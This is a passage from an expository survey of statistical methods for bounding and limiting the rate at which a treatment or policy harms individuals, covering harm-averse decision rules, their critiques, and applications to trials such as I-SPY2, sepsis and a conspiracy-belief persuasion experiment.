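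Kallus also reanalysed an experiment that offered unemployed people in France standard benefits, counselling from a public service or counselling from private firms, and recorded whether they found work within six months. Public counselling did slightly better on average than private counselling, so a policymaker might switch to it, especially if it were cheaper. The harm rate of that switch could have been zero judging by the outcomes alone, but adding data on personal traits raised the lower bound above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. The same was true of moving from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The data on traits narrowed the ranges of possible harm rates only modestly.

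This is less surprising than it sounds, because the lower bound can be positive only if some group that the traits identify does worse on average, and an ordinary comparison of average effects between groups would find that too. The upper bound is more novel, and a decision-maker needs it to apply a harm limit.

When outcomes are either good or bad, the harm rate and the average effect together also determine the conditional value at risk of the individual effects, which is the average effect among a chosen share of the worst-affected people. For example, if an intervention harms 6% of people and benefits 34%, the worst-affected 10% lose 0.6 on average, because six in ten of them lose 1 and the rest lose nothing.

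### What patients' own choices reveal

The trial with recovery rates of 21% and 49% comes from a debate that the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl began in 2023. They argued that decisions about patients should take account of the probabilities of benefit and harm, not only the average effect. In their example, the two rates are men's survival without and with a treatment for a deadly disease. They added an observational study of men who chose whether to take the treatment. Combining the two studies gives a harm rate of exactly 21%, the highest rate consistent with the trial alone.

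Patients' choices can narrow the range because a choice works like any other trait. In the observational study that Watson and Beckers invented for their version of the example, 70% of patients take the treatment and 40% of them recover. The trial shows that 49% would recover if everyone took it. The recovery rate with treatment among the 30% who decline it, call it q, must therefore satisfy

0.49 = 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × q

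so q is 70%. The same calculation for recovery without treatment completes the table:

| Patient's own choice | Share of patients | Recovery untreated | Recovery treated | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes treatment | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Declines treatment | 30% | 47% | 70% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 21% | 49% | 16% |

The 16% is the average of 10% and 30%, weighted by group size. The method works only if the two studies cover the same population.

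The same steps give a much stranger result in Mueller and Pearl's data. Among the 70% of men who would take the treatment, 70% survive with it and none without it. Among the 30% who would decline, 70% survive without it and none with it. Giving every man the treatment therefore kills 70% of those who would decline it, or 21% of all men.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that Mueller and Pearl used the men's choices only to calculate the harm rate and left them out of the conventional analysis. A conventional analysis that includes the choices shows, without using the harm rate, that treatment lowers survival by 70 percentage points among men who would decline it. It also shows that letting each man follow his own choice is a better policy than treating everyone, with 70% surviving instead of 49%.

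Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that trial and observational data together rule out a harm rate of zero exactly when they show that treatment worsens the average outcome among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. A conventional analysis therefore detects harm in the same cases as a calculation of the harm rate. Trial data alone determine the harm rate exactly only if the outcome under one of the actions is certain, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs". Dawid and Senn show that, when observational data are added, one of the actions must have a certain outcome within each group, those who would take the treatment and those who would decline it, as happens in Mueller and Pearl's example.

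The result undermines Mueller and Pearl's example, but it doesn't make the harm rate redundant. The result concerns whether the lower bound on that rate is above zero, whereas a harm limit depends on the upper bound. In the trial above, neither kind of analysis detects harm, with or without data on age. Yet the upper bound on the harm rate is 21% without that data and 6% with it.

In *Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making*, Mueller (2025) argues that traditional methods overlook important differences between individuals, and that combining experiments with observational studies gives a more precise probability of harm. The dissertation applies this approach to Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee, using schools outside the experiment as the observational data. The gain in precision varies from case to case, and is modest in Watson and Beckers's example.

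### Putting a weight on harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to include harm in a decision without setting a fixed limit. They define counterfactual harm as the amount by which a person's outcome falls short of what it would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the highest

E[U(a)] − λ × E[harm from a]

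where λ is the harm aversion. Expected value already counts a harm once, so λ is the extra weight. With λ = 1, a harm counts twice as much as an equal benefit.

The main example from Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its harm rate is 10%, while Treatment 1's is zero. Any positive weight λ on harm therefore favours Treatment 1. They say doctors also prefer Treatment 1, although a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer either.

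Aversion to harm differs from ordinary aversion to risk, as another example shows. Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it for $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment, although the trade could only have helped Alice. If the assistant instead penalises harm relative to Alice's original plan, it never cancels, because it doesn't count losses that Alice would have suffered anyway.

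When recovery is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the formula becomes a simple rule. Treating scores the recovery rate with treatment minus λ times the harm rate, and the baseline scores the recovery rate without treatment. Treating therefore scores higher when

harm rate < average effect / λ

Since the average effect is the share who benefit minus the share harmed, λ = 2 means that a treatment must benefit more than three people for each one it harms. The rule works like a harm limit that rises with the average effect. At λ = 2, an average effect of 28 points allows a harm rate of up to 14%, while an effect of 2 points allows only 1%. This avoids rejecting a very beneficial treatment for slightly exceeding a fixed limit, but it also allows a large enough benefit to justify harming a sizeable minority.

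In the hypothetical trial, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 21%, so the trial doesn't show whether the treatment passes the 14% test. Sarvet and Stensrud object that decision-makers must then choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and that different choices can give different answers. At λ = 2, the score for treating could be anywhere from 0.14 below the baseline to 0.28 above it. A decision-maker who wants the best worst case keeps the baseline, but one who wants to minimise the largest possible regret treats, because wrongly refusing could lose 0.28 and wrongly treating only 0.14. One who assumes the midpoint of the range, a harm rate of 10.5%, also treats.

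Watson and Beckers answer that the exact harm rate doesn't matter if the whole range of possible rates falls on one side of the threshold. They point to an example Dawid and Senn used to show that the harm rate stays unknown even with observational data. The harm rate in that example is at most 12%, so treatment passes at λ = 2, the value Dawid and Senn adopted. In Watson and Beckers's own example, the upper bound of 16% is still too high.

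Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model based on a meta-analysis of trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day, and a λ of 100 lowered it to 17.3. Lower doses could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%, because the average benefit barely changes near its peak. That is worthwhile if the model is right. But the model assumes that the other influences on a patient's symptoms would be the same at every dose, which a trial can't check. Without that assumption, it would produce a range for harm rather than a single figure.

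### When outcomes are partly random

So far, each patient's outcome under each action has been fixed, though unknown. Watson and Beckers drop this assumption. In their models, two identical patients can have different outcomes by chance. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery is c without treatment and b with it, where b is now a chance rather than a share. The probability of harm is then c(1 − b), the chance that the patient would have recovered without treatment but doesn't recover with it.

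This allows a weaker assumption than "the treatment harms nobody". Watson and Beckers assume instead that it lowers nobody's chance of recovery. They prove that in a group with average chances b and c, the harm rate is then at most

c(1 − b) / (c + 1 − b)

For patients who would take the treatment, that is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.70, or 8.6%, and for those who would decline it, 18.3%. The weighted average is 11.5%, below the 14% threshold, so a decision-maker with λ = 2 should treat.

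| Evidence and assumptions | Possible harm rate | Highest λ that justifies treating |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0–21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and observational study | 0–16% | 1.75 |
| Both, if treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0–11.5% | 2.44 |
| Both, if treatment harms nobody | 0 | Any |

Under the same assumption, the trial alone gives an upper bound of 14.9%, just over the threshold, and adding the observational study brings the bound below the threshold. Data can contradict the assumption but can't confirm it. In this example the data are consistent with the assumption, because the observed recovery rate of 42% lies between the trial's rates of 21% and 49%.

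However, the worst case behind the 11.5% is odd. In it, 30% of the patients who would take the treatment recover only if treated, while the other 70% have a one-in-seven chance of recovery either way. All the harm in this group falls on the 70%, whose prospects the treatment doesn't change. By this measure, even a pill with no effect does harm. If everyone has a 50% chance of recovery with or without it, 25% "would have recovered" without it and don't recover with it.

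Watson and Beckers accept this consequence. They say that a λ chosen for fixed outcomes is stricter than intended when outcomes are random, so a decision-maker could lower it, perhaps by considering how much harm the measure would assign to an ineffective treatment. A fixed harm limit has a worse problem because a 10% limit would forbid the inert pill.

### The Russian roulette objection

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, show that the problem can reverse an obvious decision. A person has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun that holds one bullet, but may switch to a seven-chamber gun that also holds one. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the results of the two guns are independent, the probability that switching saves the player is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The probability that it kills a player who would have survived is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a death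 caused counts twice as much as a life saved, the score for switching is

6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42

and the player should keep the more dangerous gun. This weighting corresponds to λ = 1, but any λ above 0.2 gives the same answer. So does a 10% limit on the harm rate, because 5/42 is 11.9%. Even swapping the six-chamber gun for an identical one would have a harm rate of 13.9%.

Dropping the extra weight on harm would avoid the problem, but Gelman and Mikhaeil note that this abandons the "do no harm" principle that motivated it. They prefer to average over the spin of the cylinder before comparing the two actions. This gives each player a chance of survival under each action, which they call a stochastic potential outcome. The chance is 5/6 with one gun and 6/7 with the other. Switching to the second gun raises every player's chance by 1/42, so the extra weight on harm has no effect.

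Gelman and Mikhaeil would not average in this way in every case. Suppose an antidote to an otherwise fatal snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition, and doctors can't test for either. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but now 5/42 of patients have genes that make the new antidote fail and the old one work. Gelman and Mikhaeil think someone who gives extra weight to harm could reasonably keep the old antidote, even though more patients would die.

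It isn't always clear whether to treat outcomes as fixed in advance or as random. They imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose social security number is divisible by 6, but could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, as with the snakebite, but the numbers are unrelated to anything relevant about the customers, so it might make more sense to treat the losses as random. They conclude that the right description depends on why the decision-maker cares about harm.

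Watson and Beckers's model and Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy both allow for chance, but the model counts cases in which a treated patient does badly and would otherwise have done well, while the remedy counts only reductions in a person's chances. If a treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery, the remedy gives a harm rate of zero, while the model can give 11.5% in the example above. A decision-maker who sets a harm limit therefore has to say which kind of harm it covers. A trial can't settle which kind to use, because guns and antidotes with the same death rates would produce the same data.

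Gelman and Mikhaeil's measure gives the more sensible answer for the guns and the inert pill. But it requires a judgement about how much of the variation in outcomes is chance and how much comes from lasting differences between people, which nobody knows for most treatments. A doctor who attributes too much to chance will overlook patients whom the treatment reliably harms.

### Whether a death caused should count for more

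Even if the harm rate were known perfectly, it might not deserve any weight. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that giving it weight will generally lead to more deaths. They cite a result by Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, who showed that a decision-maker who gives harm weight in this way acts like one who minimises deaths subject to limits on certain probabilities, including the probability of killing a patient who would otherwise have lived. Adding such limits can't bring deaths below the minimum achievable without them, and will often increase deaths. Dawid and Senn, who defend treating whenever the average effect is positive, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided" and warn that applying it in practice will cause real harm.

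A defender of the extra weight can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so the number of deaths isn't all that matters. Sarvet and Stensrud object that this distinction depends on facts nobody can check. Except in extreme cases, patients never learn whether a treatment harmed them, so nobody can observe afterwards whether a policy achieved its aim. There is no direct evidence that people divide into fixed types, such as those a treatment would kill and those it would save, and Dawid has compared such types to an "imaginary can-opener".

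This objection is serious against treating the harm rate as a target that an institution could monitor, but weaker against a limit on the upper bound of the harm rate. Kallus's formula uses only averages that a trial can measure. People who disagree about whether the types exist can therefore still agree on whether an intervention meets the limit, though they may not agree on whether the limit is worth the lives lost by imposing it.

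Sarvet and Stensrud offer another definition of harm, which avoids unobservable types. A doctor harms a patient, on this definition, by choosing a treatment with a worse expected outcome than the alternative, given what is known about similar patients. They argue that this may fit medical practice better. A doctor who prescribes a new drug that trials have shown to be as good as the old one meets the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the old drug. They acknowledge that courts often ask whether a patient would have been unharmed "but for" the doctor's action, which sounds like a question about unobservable types. But they argue that courts require near certainty, and that in such cases the ordinary probabilities of each outcome give the same answer.

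*The Application Matters* (Mikhaeil, 2026) quotes a reply to the Russian roulette example from Koch and colleagues, who defend the extra weight. They argue that the example's recommendation could be reasonable in another setting. For instance, a physician might prefer standard care because avoiding harm from a new treatment matters more than a better average result. Koch and colleagues see a utility function as expressing the decision-maker's own preferences, which depend on the context.

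Mikhaeil accepts that intuitions about guns may not carry over to medicine, so he considers what doctors mean by "first, do no harm". The phrase isn't in the Hippocratic Oath. Cedric Smith, who studied its history, traced it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Louis Lasagna, a physician who helped rethink the oath in the twentieth century, warned that following the phrase literally would deny everyone important therapy. The Hippocratic writings contain a related instruction to physicians, "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil reads as a commitment to respect each patient, not a constraint on an optimisation problem. Under modern medical ethics, patients should also weigh the benefits and risks by their own values. Mikhaeil therefore suggests that statisticians help estimate those benefits and risks rather than try to optimise the treatment decision,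 and that they put more emphasis on identifying and reducing disparities in health care.

This history weakens the claim that medical tradition requires a particular λ. But it doesn't rule out a harm limit on other grounds, and it gives little guidance to a health ministry that has to choose one policy for everyone. One possible ground, which Gelman and Mikhaeil mention, is that people may object to "social engineering" that takes away control of their lives, even if it saves more of them. That argument supports extra weight on harm mainly when people haven't agreed to the intervention, because a patient who understands the risks and still wants the treatment hasn't lost control.

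### Which baseline makes an outcome a harm

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) agree that harm should count, but they reject the baseline that Richens and colleagues use. If harm means doing worse than with no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. In the example of the disease that kills half of untreated patients, Treatment 2 saves 30 more patients in every 100 than doing nothing, but has a harm rate of 10%. Even if it were the only treatment available, a decision-maker with λ above 3 would still refuse it and let half the patients die.

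Beckers and colleagues compare all the available options at once. Since effective treatments exist, they take being cured as the default, and they count a death as a harm if the chosen action caused it. By this measure, Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients who die under it. Treatment 1 also has a 20% death rate, but if the treatments' effects are independent, Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of those patients, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. Treatment 1 still harms fewer patients, but the difference is much smaller than in Richens and colleagues' analysis, where Treatment 1 harms none and Treatment 2 harms 10%.

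The same reasoning gives doing nothing a harm rate of 46%, because at least one of the two treatments would have saved 92% of the patients who die untreated. Inaction then no longer has the special status that Sarvet and Stensrud also object to, but a harm limit can leave the doctor with no permitted option. When harm means doing worse than the baseline, keeping the baseline always passes. On Beckers and colleagues' count, a 15% limit would rule out both treatments and doing nothing. Their count also depends on what else is available. Treatment 1 would harm fewer people if Treatment 2 did not exist, although it would have the same effect on every patient.

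A limit therefore needs either a baseline that is always permitted or a fallback for when every option fails. According to Watson and Beckers, medicine usually takes existing practice as the baseline, whether that is no treatment or the standard of care, and holds new interventions to a higher standard. For a disease with an established treatment, this avoids the worst result of the "no treatment" baseline, because withdrawing the treatment counts as an intervention that could harm people. Patients whose disease has no established treatment yet don't get this protection.

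Beckers and colleagues also doubt that adding up individual harms captures everything that matters. They compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of a poor minority. Both have a harm rate of 1% and pass any limit above that, although most people would judge the second policy much more harshly. Applying the limit separately to each identifiable group would rule out the second policy if the minority were small enough. In a minority of 5,000 people, for example, the harm rate would be 20%.

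## Treatment rules with a limit on the harm rate, tested on trial data

If giving a treatment to everyone would exceed the harm limit, a decision-maker can still give it to some people. Statisticians have worked out whom to choose when people differ in known traits, such as age or type of tumour. They have tested these rules on simulated populations, trial data and patient records.

### The limit as a weight on harm

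*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) compares two groups of patients. In one, a drug benefits 80% and harms 20%. In the other, it benefits 60% and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 60 percentage points in both groups, but only treating the first adds to the harm rate, which the treatment rule must keep within a limit.

They prove that the best rule under a harm limit is to treat a group when

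average effect − λ × harm rate > 0

where both figures are for that group. They call λ a risk-aversion factor, and it plays the same role as the harm aversion in Richens and colleagues' formula. The difference is that the limit determines its value. The decision-maker starts with λ at zero, which means treating every group with a positive average effect, and adds up the harm. If the total is above α, they raise λ, which removes the groups with the most harm for their benefit, until the total falls to α. If the total was within the limit from the start, λ stays at zero and the limit changes nothing.

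Suppose the two groups are the same size. Treating both would harm 10% of the population, so under a 5% limit the decision-maker treats all of the second group and a random half of the first. The corresponding λ is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

The rule requires each group's harm rate, which a trial can't measure. One option is to use the highest rate consistent with the averages. Another is to ask experts how strongly a person's two potential outcomes are correlated. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a good outcome without and with treatment, and ρ is the correlation, then

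harm rate = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁))

In the hypothetical trial with recovery rates of 21% and 49%, the harm rate could be as high as 21%, but only if the correlation were about −0.5. At a correlation of zero the harm rate is 10.7%, and at 0.1 it is 8.7%. A 10% limit would therefore allow the treatment if experts were sure that the correlation was at least 0.1, but not if they were sure only that it was at least zero. Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation plausible in medicine.

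They also suggest a compromise, which caps patients' highest possible harm rates at the level that 90% of patients stay below. They say this keeps the harm rate within the limit with 90% probability. That doesn't follow, because the harm rate is an average over everyone, and severe harm among the remaining 10% could push it over the limit.

Wu and colleagues tested these options on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. With no limit, treatment harmed about 15% of people and 56% had a good outcome. With a 5% limit, the harm rate fell to about 5% and the share with a good outcome fell to 52%. When the experts' assumption about the correlation was wrong, the harm rate was slightly above the limit.

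They describe the loss of benefit as minor, but half of the simulated people would have had a good outcome without treatment, so the benefit of treating fell from 6 points to 2. Treating a randomly chosen third of people would have reduced both harm and benefit by about as much. The rule could do little better, because the simulated treatment had nearly the same ratio of benefit to harm for people with different traits.

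Wu and colleagues then applied the rule to records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 38% of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The outcome was survival beyond 30 days. They estimated that the doctors' actual choices had harmed between 5.5% and 7.9% of patients, depending on the assumed correlation. With no limit on harm, their model recommended the procedure for 75% of patients. With a 5% limit on the highest possible harm rate, it recommended the procedure for about as many patients as the doctors had, but for different ones. Estimated survival was higher and estimated harm lower than under the doctors' choices. With a 2% limit, the model recommended the procedure for far fewer patients.

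This is weak evidence that the rule would have saved lives. Doctors chose who had the procedure, so the result depends on the 50 recorded patient characteristics capturing every important reason for their choices. The same model selected the patients and estimated how well they would do, so its estimates may be too optimistic (the optimiser's curse). An earlier analysis of these records had raised concerns that the procedure might harm many patients, so there is some reason to doubt a model that recommends it for three-quarters of the patients.

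### Ranking by gain per unit of harm

Scauda and colleagues extend the rule to several treatments and to people already on different ones. Each group's priority score is the average gain from moving to the best treatment for that group, divided by the highest possible harm rate of the move. The decision-maker moves groups in descending order of score until the limit is reached. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' rule, because the average effect exceeds λ times the harm rate exactly when the ratio of the two exceeds λ, so λ is the score at which the decision-maker stops.

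In their example, there are two types of people and three treatments, which makes six equally large groups. Two groups are already on their best treatment. The other four could move:

| Type | Success now | Success on best treatment | Gain | Highest possible harm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8.0 |
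| 2 | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6.0 |

The switch that raises the share of people doing well from 15% to 65% has the largest gain, but it could harm all of the 15% who were already doing well. The switch from 55% to 95% has a smaller gain but goes first, because it can harm at most the 5% who do badly on the new treatment.

Moving all four groups would raise the overall success rate by 27.5 points and could harm 7.5% of people. Under a 5% limit on harm, a decision-maker who follows the scores gains 21.9 points. One who starts with the groups that have the largest gains uses up the limit on type 1 and gains 14.0 points, less than the 18.3 points from moving a random two-thirds of each group.

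The order depends on what the decision-maker assumes about the correlation between potential outcomes. If they assume it can't be negative, the scores for the 15%, 55% and 65% groups become 9.5, 14.5 and 9.2. The 55% group still goes first, but the 15% group moves ahead of the 65% group into second place.

Scauda and colleagues also prove that, when outcomes are either good or bad, people should move straight to their best treatment instead of an intermediate one, which they call "leapfrogging". For type 2, switching from the treatment with 55% success to the one with 65% would gain 10 points and could harm up to 35% of people. Switching directly to the 95% treatment would gain 40 points and harm at most 5%.

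Leapfrogging can be a mistake when outcomes have more than two levels. Suppose the current treatment gives 30% of people an outcome of 2 and the rest 0, a steady alternative gives everyone 1, and the treatment with the highest average gives 60% of people 2 and the rest 0. Moving everyone to the steady alternative raises the average from 0.6 to 1, with an expected loss of 0.3 from harm. Moving two-thirds of people to the treatment with the highest average raises the overall average by the same amount, but the expected loss from harm could be 0.4.

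### Breast cancer treatments

I-SPY2 is an ongoing trial that compares drug treatments given before breast cancer surgery. Scauda and colleagues used data on 987 patients, nine experimental treatments and a shared control. The outcome was a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained at surgery. They grouped patients by whether their tumours had hormone receptors (HR) and the protein HER2, and ranked 24 combinations of tumour type and treatment by how urgently patients should switch to a better treatment.

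They set no harm limit, so their analysis doesn't give the cost of one. The trial's raw response rates can illustrate it, using the 210 patients on the control treatment:

| Tumour type | Control patients | Response on control | Response on best treatment | Highest possible harm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR−, HER2− | 85 | 19% | 66% | 19% | 2.5 |
| HR+, HER2+ | 19 | 16% | 51% | 16% | 2.3 |
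| HR−, HER2+ | 12 | 42% | 80% | 20% | 1.9 |
| HR+, HER2− | 94 | 15% | 30% | 15% | 1.0 |

Switching all 210 patients to the best treatment for their tumour type would raise the response rate by 31 points and could harm up to 17% of them. Under a 10% limit on harm, the gain drops to 24 points. Nearly all of the loss falls on the 94 patients in the last row, none of whom would switch, although the best treatment for their tumour type doubled the response rate. Ranking the patients still helps here, because meeting the same limit by switching patients at random would gain only 18 points.

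Ranking by highest possible harm gave somewhat different priorities from ranking by average gain, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean the same order). To allow for uncertainty, Scauda and colleagues also sorted the combinations into tiers, placing one above another only if it had more than a 70% probability of a higher score. When they ranked by average gain, the top tier contained only control treatment for HR−, HER2− tumours. When they ranked by gain per unit of highest possible harm, it contained three combinations, all with the control treatment.

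The data are too limited for firm conclusions. The 80% response rate in the table comes from 15 patients. In simulations with groups as small as the trial's, the ranking identified only about half of the true top three or top six. Picking the best of several treatments also exaggerates its advantage. Scauda and colleagues warn against using the analysis as clinical advice, partly because the available treatments changed over time and depended on tumour subtype, so the patients behind each raw rate may differ in kind.

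### Conformal policy learning

If the estimated chances of a good outcome are wrong, a rule based on them can exceed its limit on the harm rate. Jin and Egami avoid this with conformal policy learning. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out data to guarantee an error rate even when the underlying model is poor.

The analyst first divides the trial participants into a training set and a calibration set. The analyst uses the training set to estimate how traits affect outcomes and to score each person. The score is again the estimated gain divided by the highest possible harm rate.

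Nobody can see which people in the calibration set were harmed, so the analyst uses a proxy. It flags a person as possibly harmed if they were treated and did badly, or were untreated and did well. Anyone the treatment would harm does badly with it and well without it, so the proxy flags them in either arm. It also flags many people the treatment wouldn't harm.

To reduce these false flags, the analyst keeps only the more informative arm for each kind of person. Among the young patients, 40% recover untreated and 90% recover treated. The proxy flags 40% of the untreated and 10% of the treated, so the analyst keeps the treated. Among the old patients, 2% recover untreated and 8% recover treated. The proxy flags 2% of the untreated and 92% of the treated, so the analyst keeps the untreated.

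When a new patient arrives, the analyst counts the flagged people in the calibration set whose scores are at least as high as the patient's, and calculates

p = (1 + number of such people) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

The p-value p is roughly the highest harm rate that could result from treating everyone with a score at least as good as the patient's. The patient gets the treatment if p is at most α and the estimated effect is positive.

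Suppose the calibration set contains 500 young patients, 50 of them flagged, and 500 old patients, 10 of them flagged. Young patients have the higher score, so a new patient's p-value is 51/1,001 (5.1%) if the patient is young and 61/1,001 (6.1%) if old. A 10% limit allows treatment for both groups, and a 5.5% limit allows it only for the young.

The method keeps the chance that a new patient is both treated and harmed to at most 10%. If the analyst could identify everyone whom the treatment would harm, they could line up the calibration set and the new patient with those people at the front, in order of their scores. The new patient comes from the same population and is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so the chance of being in the first 10% is at most 10%. A patient whom the treatment would harm is treated only if they are in that first 10%. The real flags cover everyone who would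 be harmed and some others, so using them can only move such a patient further back, and the limit still holds.

This argument holds even if the model is wrong. A bad model produces a poor ranking, which reduces the benefit but doesn't break the limit. The argument requires outcomes that are either good or bad, known probabilities of assignment to each arm, and new patients from the same population as the trial. The guarantee holds on average over repeated trials, so the rule learned from any one trial may exceed the limit.

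The guarantee also doesn't protect each group separately. Jin and Egami suggest calibrating within a group when that matters. The group's calibration set must then be large enough, because p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of people in that set. With a 2.5% limit and fewer than 39 people in the set, nobody in the group could be treated.

### Simulations with the worst possible harm

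Jin and Egami ran simulations with 500 to 2,000 participants and a 10% limit on the harm rate, repeating each 200 times. Conformal policy learning kept the harm rate close to 10% in all four settings, including when the model had the wrong form or lacked some of the relevant traits. Three alternatives far exceeded the limit. The first ignored harm, the second relied on the estimated harm bounds, and the third assumed that potential outcomes were not negatively correlated.

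The simulated populations were built with as much harm as their average outcomes allowed, which made that last assumption false. The comparison therefore shows what happens when the assumption fails, but not how often it fails among real patients. If potential outcomes are usually positively correlated, conformal policy learning will be stricter than its stated limit requires and will give up some benefit as a result.

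Jin and Egami's version for observational data has a weaker guarantee. It holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires an accurate model of either the outcomes or the choice of treatment. It also assumes no hidden confounding. In a simulation with a 5% limit, the harm rate could moderately exceed the limit when both models were wrong.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami also applied their method to a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, who asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their belief in it. A version of ChatGPT then tried to change some participants' minds and had a neutral conversation with the others. Costello and colleagues found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

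Jin and Egami counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome, so a person is harmed if they would score below 50 after a neutral conversation but 50 or above after the persuasive one. They set a limit of 2.5% on the harm rate and tested the rule on 667 people whose data they had not used to develop it.

| Policy | People given the persuasive conversation | Estimated highest harm rate | Estimated share below 50 |
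|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The limit reduced the benefit from 17 points to 15, or by about a ninth. Selecting people at random to get the same reduction in the highest harm rate would have left a benefit of only 11 points. The rule did better because it favoured people with firm beliefs, who were unlikely to drop below 50 after a neutral conversation.

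It is less clear whether the trade is a good one. Among the 667 people, the limit prevented at most about 10 harms, and about 13 fewer people ended up below 50. The figure of 13 already has any harms subtracted. Someone who weighs harms and benefits equally would therefore treat everyone, and only giving harms more weight than benefits could justify the limit.

The estimates are also uncertain. The 2.5% figure has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the test can't confirm that the rule met its limit. The cut-off at 50 is crude, because a rise in belief from 49 to 51 can count as harm while a rise from 60 to 90 doesn't.

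### Trials with very few people

A small trial has too little data for detailed estimates of how outcomes vary with traits. *Starting Small* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) proposes rules that use only the random assignment and the outcomes to decide whether to treat everyone or no one. The rules give each harm twice the weight of a benefit, which corresponds to λ = 1, instead of setting a harm limit.

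Suppose a trial treats one of its two participants, chosen at random, and both survive. If both would have survived with or without the treatment, this result had a probability of 100%, because either assignment would have produced it. The other possibilities are that the treatment saved the treated person, that it would have killed the untreated person, or both. In each of these cases, the opposite assignment would have produced a different result, so the probability was 50%.

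For a larger trial, the analyst considers every way of dividing the participants into those the treatment would save, those it would kill, and those who would live or die regardless. For each division, the analyst calculates how likely the random assignment was to produce the observed result. One of Christy and Kowalski's rules acts on the division that makes the observed result most likely. The other averages over all the divisions, starting from the assumption that they are equally plausible.

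They applied both rules to a trial by Zabet and colleagues of high-dose vitamin C in 28 sepsis patients. Within 28 days, 9 of the 14 untreated patients died, and 2 of the 14 treated patients did. The most likely division of the patients is 21 whom vitamin C would save and 7 whom it would kill. Both rules lead to treatment, as do a rule based on the average effect and one based on the bounds on the harm rate.

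A harm limit would be much harder to apply to this trial. The most likely division implies a harm rate of 25%. Averaging over divisions gives 2.5 people harmed, or 9%. The usual upper bound on the harm rate is 14%, which is lower than 25% because its calculation takes the death rates in the two arms as exact. A 10% limit would allow vitamin C if applied to the 9% figure and forbid it if applied to either of the other two.

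The most likely division is also only slightly more likely than some others. The observed result had a probability of 15% if 21 patients were saved and 7 killed, and could have had a probability of 13% if 14 were saved and none killed. Ten larger trials of vitamin C later gave mixed results, and Christy and Kowalski suggest that harm to some patients may help explain why. A simpler explanation is that the small trial overestimated the average benefit by chance.

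For trials of 2 to 50 people, they calculated each rule's expected result in the worst case. The rule based on the most likely division often did better than the one based on the bounds. But they point out that ignoring the data and tossing a coin would beat all the rules on this test, so doing well on it is not a strong reason to prefer any of them.

### Sequences of decisions

Doctors often revise a treatment many times, and each decision can affect later ones. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who could have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages has the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication has a total of 29 and a harm rate of one quarter.

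The method subtracts a penalty from each recorded outcome, equal to a fixed weight times the estimated chance that the action was worse than a reference action. A standard learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the best long-run total of these penalised outcomes. As with other penalties, this gives the same result as setting some limit, in this case on total harm over time. The estimated chance of harm assumes a particular joint distribution for the two potential outcomes, including their correlation. The method also assumes that the records contain every factor that affects both the treatment and what follows.

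Li and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8% compared with the reference combination. With a penalty weight of 5 and an assumed correlation of zero, the score was 5.11 and the harm rate 8.1%. The treatments in the records scored 3.35, so the penalty reduced the policy's improvement over them by about a third.

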